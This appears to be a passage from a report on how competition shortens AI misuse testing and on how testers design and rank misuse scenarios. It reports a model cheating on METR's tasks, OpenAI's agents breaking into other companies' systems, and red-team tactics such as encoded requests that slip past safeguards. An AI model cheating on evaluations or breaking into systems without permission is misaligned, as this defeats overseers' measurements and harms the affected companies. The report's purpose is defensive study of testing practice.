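In the model, risk can also rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both. A leading team that can see a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead.

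*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the paper's model, two firms can change speed at any time, while knowledge about safety advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. If this risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader has reason to pause. In between, the firms may settle into either pattern.

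Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer than Armstrong and colleagues' to how AI companies release products, because its firms watch each other and respond instead of choosing once. But those firms hold back because a disaster would hurt them all, and most misuse doesn't do that. When scammers use one company's chatbot, its competitors don't lose profits, so the model's low-risk case, in which both firms race, probably fits ordinary misuse better.

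In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people play such a race. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but added to their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. In a later look at the data, they found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker, since its statistical significance depends on whether the analysis includes each player's first move. The experiment also can't show how people would have behaved without a rival, because everyone in it had one.

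### Why misuse testing may be cut first

A firm under pressure can also save time on testing whether its product works, but it has stronger reasons to keep those tests. When a product works badly, customers notice and stop paying. The harm from misuse often falls on people who never bought the product, such as the women whom Grok's users digitally undressed. In the model, *s* is higher for malfunctions than for misuse.

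Suppose that *s* is 0.8 for function and 0.2 for misuse, and that everything else is equal. The best times for the two kinds of testing are then:

| Cost of a day's delay | Function testing | Misuse testing |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 30 days | 16 days |
| $5 million | 21 days | 7 days |
| $10 million | 14 days | none |

Competition shortens function testing and misuse testing by the same number of days, which is less than a third of the function testing but more than half of the misuse testing. If delay becomes expensive enough, the firm does no misuse testing but still spends two weeks checking that the product works.

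Misuse testing has no set end point, which makes it easier to cut short under competitive pressure. If a manager launches a product before it reaches the pass mark on a function test, others can see that a step was skipped. Ending misuse testing a week early leaves no missing result to explain, and the manager may never learn what the testers would have found. Each serious finding also delays the launch further because it requires a fix and another round of tests, so a manager who wants to keep the launch date has some reason not to test too thoroughly.

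One exception is a shop whose assistant pays out improper refunds. The shop loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to test for that kind of fraud. The model predicts that firms will neglect testing mainly where the victims have no dealings with the firm, or where customers don't realise that the product is harming them, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Evidence from biology and software

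Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and the first to publish a shape gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these scores to test whether competition lowers quality. They estimated how important each protein looked beforehand by predicting how many citations its structure would receive, then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of that ranking with proteins at the 10th.

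The important proteins were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein used a comparison group of publicly funded consortia, which publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals and care less about being first. Quality also fell with importance in the consortia, but less steeply. After subtracting the consortia's pattern, Hill and Stein estimate that competition sped up the work by over four months and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

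A more direct comparison gives weaker support. Structures that were actually caught in a race took about five months less, but their quality was almost the same as that of other structures. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the races they fear, and that the races discovered later are a poor measure of that fear. They tested this with a survey that randomly varied the threat. Structural biologists who imagined that a rival was almost certainly working on the same project said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined that they were probably alone. An index of the quality checks they would do was only 3.4% lower, although the drop was between 5% and 10% for repeating key experiments and running extra ones. The results come from 309 of the more than 3,000 people contacted and concern an imaginary project, but they suggest that competition shortens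 the work a lot and reduces checking by a smaller amount.

Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment at around $120,000 a time. Software firms can repair their mistakes far more cheaply, which affects how carefully they test before release. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents an economic model of a firm that can release a program with bugs and send out a *patch*, or repair, afterwards. A patch costs about the same to write for a thousand customers as for a million, so the firm has a reason to launch early, win a large market and fix the program later. When the model includes a second firm, the firm whose product customers value more launches earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, and spends more on patches.

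Developers can also test for too long, since customers lose out while they wait. In their model, a monopolist releases its program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Competition can also lead firms to fix flaws sooner after release. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, studied how quickly real software firms fixed security flaws. Firms whose customers could compare them with makers of similar products released patches 52 days sooner on average. The risk that another firm with the same flaw would patch first, and so reveal it, brought patches forward by about 24 days.

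A developer that hosts its own AI model can repair it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering update. In the stopping-time model, this lowers *D* because the harm continues only until the repair. If quick repairs halve *D*, the best stopping time falls by seven days and the expected harm left at launch stays the same, so the only benefit is an earlier launch. Repairs also can't undo some harm, such as the spread of fake nudes that an image generator made before it was patched.

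### What pushes the other way

Drug companies also race to market, yet they test for years. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market forces make such companies pay for more of the harm they cause. A legal minimum would directly limit how low *T* could go, while most of the other pressures affect *T* through *s*.

*Reputation* raises *s* if customers find out that a product has hurt people, blame the right company and avoid it. Buyers usually can't judge a complex AI system's safety before something goes wrong, so reputation works best against misuse that makes the news. Concern for others also raises *s*. Askell and colleagues stress that companies are made up of people who care what their products do, and that assuming that firms seek only profit is a worst case that can become self-fulfilling.

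*Liability* raises *s* by making the firm compensate victims. Raising *s* from 0.2 to 0.4 would add seven days of testing and cut the expected harm left at launch from $100 million to $50 million. Liability is weakest where the danger is greatest, because a firm can't pay out more than it owns. Courts may also struggle to hold any one company responsible for diffuse harm, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online.

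*Business customers* can change two terms. A bank that buys an assistant will lose money if criminals use it against the bank, so it can demand evidence of testing and buy from another developer if the evidence is weak. That raises *s*. It also lowers *c*, because launching early wins no sales from a buyer who is waiting for test results. But a bank will ask mostly about dangers to itself and its clients, and has less reason to ask about harm the same model could cause to other people.

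Automation raises *k* because attacker programs, like those OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra, can try far more inputs in a day than people can. If they doubled *k* to 0.2, a firm without rivals would test for 11 or 12 days instead of 16, and the expected harm left at launch would still halve. A firm with rivals would test for the same seven days as before, and its expected harm would also halve. These gains depend on developers fixing problems as fast as the programs find them, and a program will help little with kinds of misuse that nobody has thought to have it test. Rivals can also buy the same tools. If everyone launches faster and a day's delay becomes twice as expensive, the expected harm left at launch returns to its original level.

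## What is known about how much time testing gets

Little public information exists about how long AI models are tested before release, and most of it concerns OpenAI. It consists of complaints from outside testers, a few dates in those testers' reports, and two newspaper investigations that rely mainly on anonymous sources. These sources show that some models got only days or weeks of testing, but they give much weaker support for the claim that competition was the cause.

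### GPT-4o's single week

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was the first major test of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for checking whether a model could help cause catastrophes such as biological attacks. That July, The Washington Post reported that testers had compressed these evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The article's three main sources, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, that some of the safety team felt pressured to meet it, and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

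A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the team had a single week for testing and said the timing had been "squeezed", but thought it was enough time to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed for weeks beforehand and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Company leaders had also agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners", that it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and that it would allow more time in future.

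This is the best-established case because both sides agree on how long the tests lasted. The fallback also made it easier to report bad results honestly, since they would not have delayed OpenAI's launch. But rehearsals only speed up the collection of results. The preparedness team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results and recommend changes.

The short time given to the GPT-4o tests may not have been an isolated case. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, before those tests, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date.

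### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models. Some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Eight people described the change. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports them as saying that GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, and that some of its worrying abilities were found only after two months. A person testing o3, a model OpenAI was about to release, called the new approach "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

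The sources also complained about which models OpenAI tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explains that OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as for biological weapons. These involve *fine-tuning*, or further training on chosen data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary requests don't reveal. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI also ran some tests on *checkpoints*, versions saved while a model is still in development, and a former technical employee called this bad practice.

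OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. It said no common standard requires fine-tuning and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

At least some of OpenAI's testing had shrunk earlier than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests. GPT-4o's preparedness tests had taken just one week eleven months before. Some testers had only days with o3, but The Decoder reported in a separate article that METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own, had three weeks with o3 and the smaller o4-mini.

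### Dates from outside testers

METR's reports contain some of the few precise dates available. The table adds them to the times from the two newspaper investigations.

| Model | Tester | Time before release | What the testers worked with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI staff and outside testers | 6 months | Pre-release model |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | OpenAI's preparedness team | 1 week | Model intended for launch |
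| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 1 week | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | Pre-release models, with simple agent software |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | Two checkpoints, with some access to the model's written reasoning |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning |

METR's three dated testing windows did not get steadily shorter. They are only a rough guide to misuse testing, because METR mainly studies the danger of AI systems acting on their own, and its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max explicitly excludes misuse. Other outside groups do cover misuse. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of offensive hacking and of the model's ability to plan laboratory work.

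Even exact dates for a testing period can overstate how much time testers could use. METR received a first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun its tests. Apart from some work on the first checkpoint, all the results in its report date from after that notice. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on 19 November.

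Testers who run out of time also tend to underestimate what a model can do, and so what a patient adversary could do with it. METR said it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" with only simple *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model act as an agent. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it expected that more effort would have brought out higher performance.

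More time would not solve every problem. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete with a 50% success rate, in hours of skilled human work. The model cheated so often that the result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. It needed better tasks, because extra weeks with the same ones would probably have produced more cheating.

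### Limits on access

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Developers often made testers share a single connection to the model, with a cap on requests. The testers quickly reached the cap and could not run large evaluations before release.

Tests of agents can use so many *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model processes, that two weeks of access under a tight usage cap may allow less testing than two days without one. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task, so one attempt at each of METR's 170 tasks could use up to 5.4 billion. However, METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens per attempt.

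Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because developers let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. That gives testers a reason to keep quiet about short windows, so the published complaints may understate the problem. But testers who want more access also have a reason to stress how little they get. Axios did not report how many testers had lost time or which companies had cut it, so its report is weaker evidence than METR's dates.

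Money also limits testing. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Outside testing may also be shifting away from the days before release. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six reports from 2025 on models METR evaluated in partnership with developers, but only two from 2026, when METR also carried out two broader risk assessment exercises. METR published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 on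 12 March 2026, when the model was already public and a month after the date METR gives for the report. If this shift continues, a short testing window before release will be weaker evidence that a developer allows little outside testing overall.

### Late and incomplete safety reports

OpenAI published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, almost three months after the model's launch. METR's report on the model had come out the day before. OpenAI's preparedness team had finished its week of tests in the spring, but outsiders could not read the full account of them while the press and OpenAI disagreed that summer about whether a week had been enough.

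A report can also appear on time but lack an important result. According to The Decoder, the safety report for o3-mini described how GPT-4o did on a biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for any newer model. What an adversary might get out of last year's model is a poor guide to what they might get out of a stronger one.

The American and British government institutes for AI safety examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's o1 and called their findings preliminary and partial (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They warned that an updated version might give different results, and said nobody should read the findings as a judgement on whether the model was fit for release.

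### Changes to companies' own commitments

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework four days after the Financial Times report, though the report is unlikely to have prompted the revision, since a policy of this length takes more than four days to write. One change was a growing set of automated tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests had to keep up with this "faster cadence". Every model the policy covers goes through the automated tests. Slower "deep dives", which can include expert red teaming and laboratory studies, check that the automated tests measure the right things. Under the policy, OpenAI commits to independent testing of dangerous abilities only if it judges that a release warrants it, and then only "when available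 and feasible".

Another change in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area where another developer has released a system that could contribute to severe harm without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

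The reasoning behind the clause is that safeguards on one product prevent less harm once people can get the same help elsewhere. This holds if the rival's system is as capable and as easy to obtain. If it is weaker or harder to obtain, OpenAI's safeguards still prevent a good deal of harm. OpenAI would judge which is the case. The clause does not mention testing time, but a developer that requires fewer safeguards also has fewer to test.

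Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version replaced that unconditional promise with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The policy adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

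Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race where even one rival's protections are weak or unknown, which is when the pressure to hurry is likely to be greatest. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times but kept the appendix that contains these promises.

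Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited a political climate hostile to regulation, future requirements that a single company might find impossible to meet, and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A few more days before each launch would not fix this shortage of time, because it comes from the pace of new models.

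A longer gap between tests can allow more careful testing. In an earlier revision, in October 2024, Anthropic changed the interval for its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough work.

Companies are not completely free to set these policies. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

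### The July 2026 open letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition whose signatories say that no lab can slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. The petition had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

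The blogger thezvi reproduces the open letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter says that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. It also says that both countries and companies are under competitive pressure.

Unlike the newspapers' sources, the signatories gave their names. Some of them help decide how fast their companies move, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter is therefore good evidence that such people feel the pressure. It is weaker evidence of how strong the pressure is, because executives may prefer to describe their speed as forced on them. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company also helped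 shape the letter's wording.

### How well days measure testing

A count of days leaves out how many people were testing and what tools they had. Suppose ten people test one model for 26 weeks and a hundred people test the next for one week. The time falls by 96%, but the work falls by only 62%, from 1,300 person-days to 500. If the second team also has programs that run thousands of tests overnight, it may try more inputs than the first. OpenAI also had many people test at once for GPT-4o, booking evaluators in several cities for the same week.

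Later models may also need less work. GPT-4's testers had to invent many of their methods, while testers of a modest update can reuse old tests and focus on what has changed. If a developer used to test one release for 24 weeks and now tests eight smaller ones for three weeks each, its total testing time is the same.

However, some parts of testing are hard to speed up. GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its worrying abilities, and four times as many people probably would not have found them in two weeks, since testers learn from one another's discoveries. The drop from six months to one week therefore exaggerates how much testing was lost, but it probably reflects a real loss of the slow, exploratory testing that finds new forms of misuse.

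Developers sometimes accept long delays. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI postponed the release of Astra in August 2026 over fears that hackers would use it. For two weeks that year, OpenAI also paused one kind of training on models intended for release while it secured its research environments, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. These decisions show that a company in a close race can pause its work. But OpenAI made them in a year when its own agents had broken into other companies' systems, so they are weak evidence of how long it tests a routine release.

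Safety concerns can reduce testing. Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own in July, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the company then stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems.

### Whether competition is the cause

The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition. The Decoder reports that they said OpenAI was trying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, and TechBriefly adds the Chinese company DeepSeek. Testers can see that a schedule is short, but unless they were present when managers set it, they are inferring the motive. The Washington Post's sources said only that OpenAI's leaders had chosen the launch date for GPT-4o. A company without rivals could also leave too little time for testing, since in the stopping-time model even a monopolist tests for less time than the public would like.

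OpenAI offers a different explanation, saying that better training methods produce new models more often and that automation makes each round of tests faster. Both explanations can be true, because a company that can improve its model every few weeks still has to decide whether to release each improvement, and a rival's launch gives it a reason to release.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies are better evidence, because both companies state in them that rivals' actions can change the requirements they set for themselves. But those statements are about safeguards and pauses, and a company could relax its rules on both without shortening its tests.

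Isolating the effect of competition on testing time would require a comparison like Hill and Stein's of racing biologists with publicly funded consortia. A researcher could compare releases that a developer made just before an expected rival launch with similarly novel releases it made when no rival was close. That would need start and end dates for dozens of releases from several companies, along with the number of testers and the amount of computing they used. The table above has six rows, all for models from one company, and the press is more likely to hear about a rushed test than an unhurried one.

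## Choosing which misuses to test

Testers have to decide what to try first, whether they have one week or six months. They turn the harms they worry about into scenarios, because they can't tell from a broad category like "fraud" what to ask the product for or which answers would count as failures.

### How to write a scenario

A tester can write a scenario in five steps. Take the shop's customer-service assistant again, which can look up orders and issue refunds.

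1. *List what the product lets a user do.* The list should come from the product itself, because advertising leaves things out. The shop may advertise quick answers, but its assistant can also read addresses and pay out money.
2. *List the people involved and what they want.* A fraudster wants refunds and a stalker wants an address. A customer with a dirty bath only wants to know whether two cleaning products are safe to mix.
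3. *Join functions and goals into routes to harm.* It helps to start from the harm and work backwards. Before the stalker can turn up at a customer's door they need the address, and to get it from the assistant they have to pass as the customer.
4. *Find the step where the product would help most.* The stalker already knows the customer's name and can travel without help. The address is the hard part, so the test should concentrate on it.
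5. *Write a test with a clear failure condition.* Two graders could easily disagree about whether the assistant "handles personal data badly". They are much less likely to disagree about whether it revealed part of an address to someone who hadn't logged in as that customer.

The customer with the dirty bath has no harmful goal, so the tester asks instead how an ordinary question could lead to an injury. The assistant fails if it calls a dangerous mixture safe or answers without a warning. The list of people should include those who never use the product, such as the customer whose address the stalker wants.

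### Microsoft's scheme

Microsoft's red team describes each test under five headings. The table applies them to two of the cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues report.

| Heading | What it covers | A video-processing application | A chatbot and a user in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under test | An application built on generative AI | A chatbot built on a language model |
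| Actor | The person the tester plays | An adversarial user | Someone who expresses depressive thoughts or an intent to self-harm |
| Tactics | How the tester proceeds | Examine the application's services, then send it a malicious file | Hold long role-played conversations |
| Weakness | What makes the harm possible | An outdated software component | Inadequate safety training |
| Impact | The resulting harm | Access to internal resources | Damage to the user's mental health |

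The weakness in the video application was a well-known kind of software flaw and had nothing to do with the AI model. Testers who drew their scenarios only from a list of AI harms would have missed it.

Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting there, because testers who start from an attack technique are less likely to find anything that matters outside the laboratory. They then ask what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, some larger models can read encoded text, so testers should check whether an encoded request gets past the models' safeguards. This test would probably be wasted on a small model that can't read the encoding. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak. A list of scenarios can therefore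 go out of date when the developer replaces the model, even if the product's functions stay the same.

The actor can be an ordinary user. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it, yet most safety research assumes an adversary. In one test, they asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying gender, then labelled the genders by hand in 50 images per request. A single image of a male boss doesn't prove bias, so the failure condition in a test like this has to be a proportion of the images.

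Failure is harder to define when the user is in distress. Microsoft's team has been writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe the situation, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harms to the user by severity.

### The threat models for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also works backwards from harm in its threat models for GPT-6 Astra, but concentrates on catastrophes. For biological and chemical weapons, it considers two levels of danger, a novice pursuing a known pathogen and an expert pursuing a new one. The actors it considers include lone individuals, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents. OpenAI works with specialists to identify the bottlenecks on the way to a weapon and how they differ between these actors.

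For the novice level, OpenAI wrote three representative scenarios, each with a different pathogen and a different actor. It used them to build a framework that covers the whole process of making a weapon, and it tests its safeguards against this framework. It is developing four more scenarios for the expert level. To prepare, it held a two-day workshop with 25 specialists, who helped identify bottlenecks such as designing something new and practical help in the laboratory.

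OpenAI keeps the three scenarios private because publishing them could help an attacker, but it has shown them to selected outside organisations for comment. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means no one else can judge whether OpenAI chose the right three. OpenAI says its safeguards cover a much broader range of risks than these scenarios.

OpenAI worries less about a single dangerous answer than about persistent questioning, because it thinks an attacker would need tailored help at many steps. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers, and each attempt to get one has a 20% chance of success. The chance of getting all ten is about one in ten million with one attempt per answer, but 32% with up to ten attempts per answer. The numbers are invented and the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but the example shows why a scenario should state how many times the attacker can try, and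 why OpenAI relies on banning accounts as well as on refusals.

For cybersecurity, the catastrophes are an attack on industrial systems, an attack on international finance, and an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software. OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort each attack would take, for well-resourced attackers and for smaller operations.

OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permitted steps, spread over several sessions, accounts, products and tools, into something harmful, so it assesses risk across a whole operation or campaign. A tester who graded each answer separately could pass every one and miss the attack, so the failure condition has to apply to what the answers achieve together. The same problem arises in OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence, where typically no single message reveals what the user intends.

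Some of OpenAI's scenarios involve no malicious person. OpenAI tests how Astra treats users under 18, for whom limits on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance are stricter than for adults. It also considers cases in which Astra itself breaks into a system without authorisation.

### A worked example: editing photographs of people

Suppose a social network is about to add an image editor advertised for changing backgrounds, lighting and clothes. The testers want to know whether someone could use it to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

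Testers start by listing the product's functions. A user of this photo editor can upload a photograph or pick one that somebody else has posted. The editor keeps the face recognisable, produces a new version in seconds and can publish the result as a reply to the original. Publishing belongs on the list even though the company advertises only the editing.

The actors include a former partner who wants revenge, an extortionist who wants money and a pupil who thinks a fake nude of a classmate would be funny. Many people who would never have looked for such a tool may also use it to copy a trend. A user acting in good faith might ask for a summer outfit and get a picture far more revealing than they wanted. The person in the photograph may not use the network at all.

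On most of these routes, someone finds a photograph, alters it and shares it. Finding a photograph is already easy on a social network. Altering one convincingly takes skill or a specialised app, so the editor helps most at that step. A determined former partner may already have such an app and gain little from the editor, while a casual user gains a lot from a button next to every picture. Sharing needs a separate test, because a fake posted under the victim's own post immediately reaches people who know them.

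Testers must not harm anyone themselves. A guide from Indicator, by the founder of Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, warns testers never to generate a nude of an identifiable person and recommends using synthetic images or pictures of objects instead. For requests involving children, testers can disconnect the image generator and check only whether the product would have blocked the request.

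The editor can't verify that the person in a photograph has consented, so the safest failure condition ignores consent. The editor fails if it returns a picture showing the person nude or more sexualised than in the original. The publishing test fails if such a picture appears on the network. A swimwear shop will sometimes want edits that this rule forbids, so testers should also run a set of legitimate requests and count how many the editor refuses.

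Finally, testers need to consider the failure rate together with the expected number of users. If an image editor fails twice in 1,000 misuse attempts, a thousand attempts a month will produce about two abusive images a month, and a million attempts a day will produce about 2,000 a day.

### What regulators found about Grok

Grok, developed by xAI, offered very similar functions. The most detailed public findings about what xAI and X Corp., the operator of X, assessed beforehand are in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which applies Canada's privacy law to both companies.

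In March 2025 xAI enabled the @Grok account, which answers users publicly on X, to make images, and about a month later to edit them. In July it introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at preserving a person's face. On 23 and 24 December it added a button for editing any picture on X, including other people's. The companies say they learned of the abuse on 28 December. Outside estimates of how many sexualised images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January range from 1.8 million to about 3 million. The higher estimate, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, includes more than 23,000 images of children.

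X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of Grok's previous image model but did not update the assessment for Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, which it considered merely "an alternative means of access" to existing services. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner disagreed, because everyone who can see a conversation can see the pictures @Grok posts in it, while pictures made elsewhere in Grok reach other people only if the user shares them. In the worked example, a tester who listed publishing as a separate function would have noticed this difference.

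xAI had foreseen that people might use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its other safeguards, it limited the number of requests from people who weren't logged in, so that an abuser would probably need an account that xAI could block. It rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner found that it had not considered the possibility of large numbers of users making them. In other words, xAI had identified the harm and the lone abuser but had missed the crowd.

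These findings concern written privacy assessments, and the companies may have done other testing. Both companies dispute the conclusions. They say they had safeguards in place, that adversarial users got around them, and that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate. But misuse testing should look for workarounds that ordinary users find within days of a launch.

X's safety teams had also repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people cited in the Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under the EU's law on online platforms assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk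 item".

European regulators have not yet decided whether X's assessments broke the law. The European Commission said it would examine whether X had sent it a risk report before deploying Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In Britain, Ofcom's investigation was still open in October and had reached no finding on X's assessment of illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). That investigation can't settle what Grok's developer, xAI, did, because the British law behind it doesn't cover the company, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026).

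### Ranking scenarios

Testers usually have more scenarios than time, so they rank them by severity, likelihood and uplift. One way to combine the three is to estimate how much harm the product would add:

added harm = severity × (cases with the product − cases without it)

Severity is the harm done in one case. The number of cases reflects likelihood, and the difference between the number with the product and the number without it reflects uplift. The table applies this to the image editor, with invented numbers.

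| Scenario | Severity | Monthly cases without the editor | Monthly cases with it | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | 50 | 200 | 300 | 5,000 |
| Former partner | 10 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Crowd copying a trend | 5 | 100 | 50,100 | 250,000 |
| Good-faith user gets a revealing picture | 1 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The extortionist does the most harm per case, but the crowd adds by far the most harm in total. If the testers expected the crowd to add only 50 cases a month instead of 50,000, their estimate of its added harm would fall to 250, and it would drop to the bottom of the list. xAI's "low" rating may have been wrong because of a similar underestimate.

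Testers should be wary of a low ranking based on a guess about likelihood, particularly when a test would take little time or money. They can also redo the ranking using the highest number of cases they find believable, and test any scenario that moves to the top.

The formula works badly for catastrophes because their severity is enormous and nobody can estimate their likelihood confidently. A small change in the estimated likelihood can move a pandemic from the top of the list to the bottom. OpenAI picks its catastrophic scenarios for their severity and examines each in depth. Within each scenario, it prioritizes attacks that could be reused widely, but keeps narrower failures on the list if they would enable an important step towards severe harm. Testers of the image editor would similarly put sexual images of children at the top, whatever the formula gave.

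### Finding gaps with a grid

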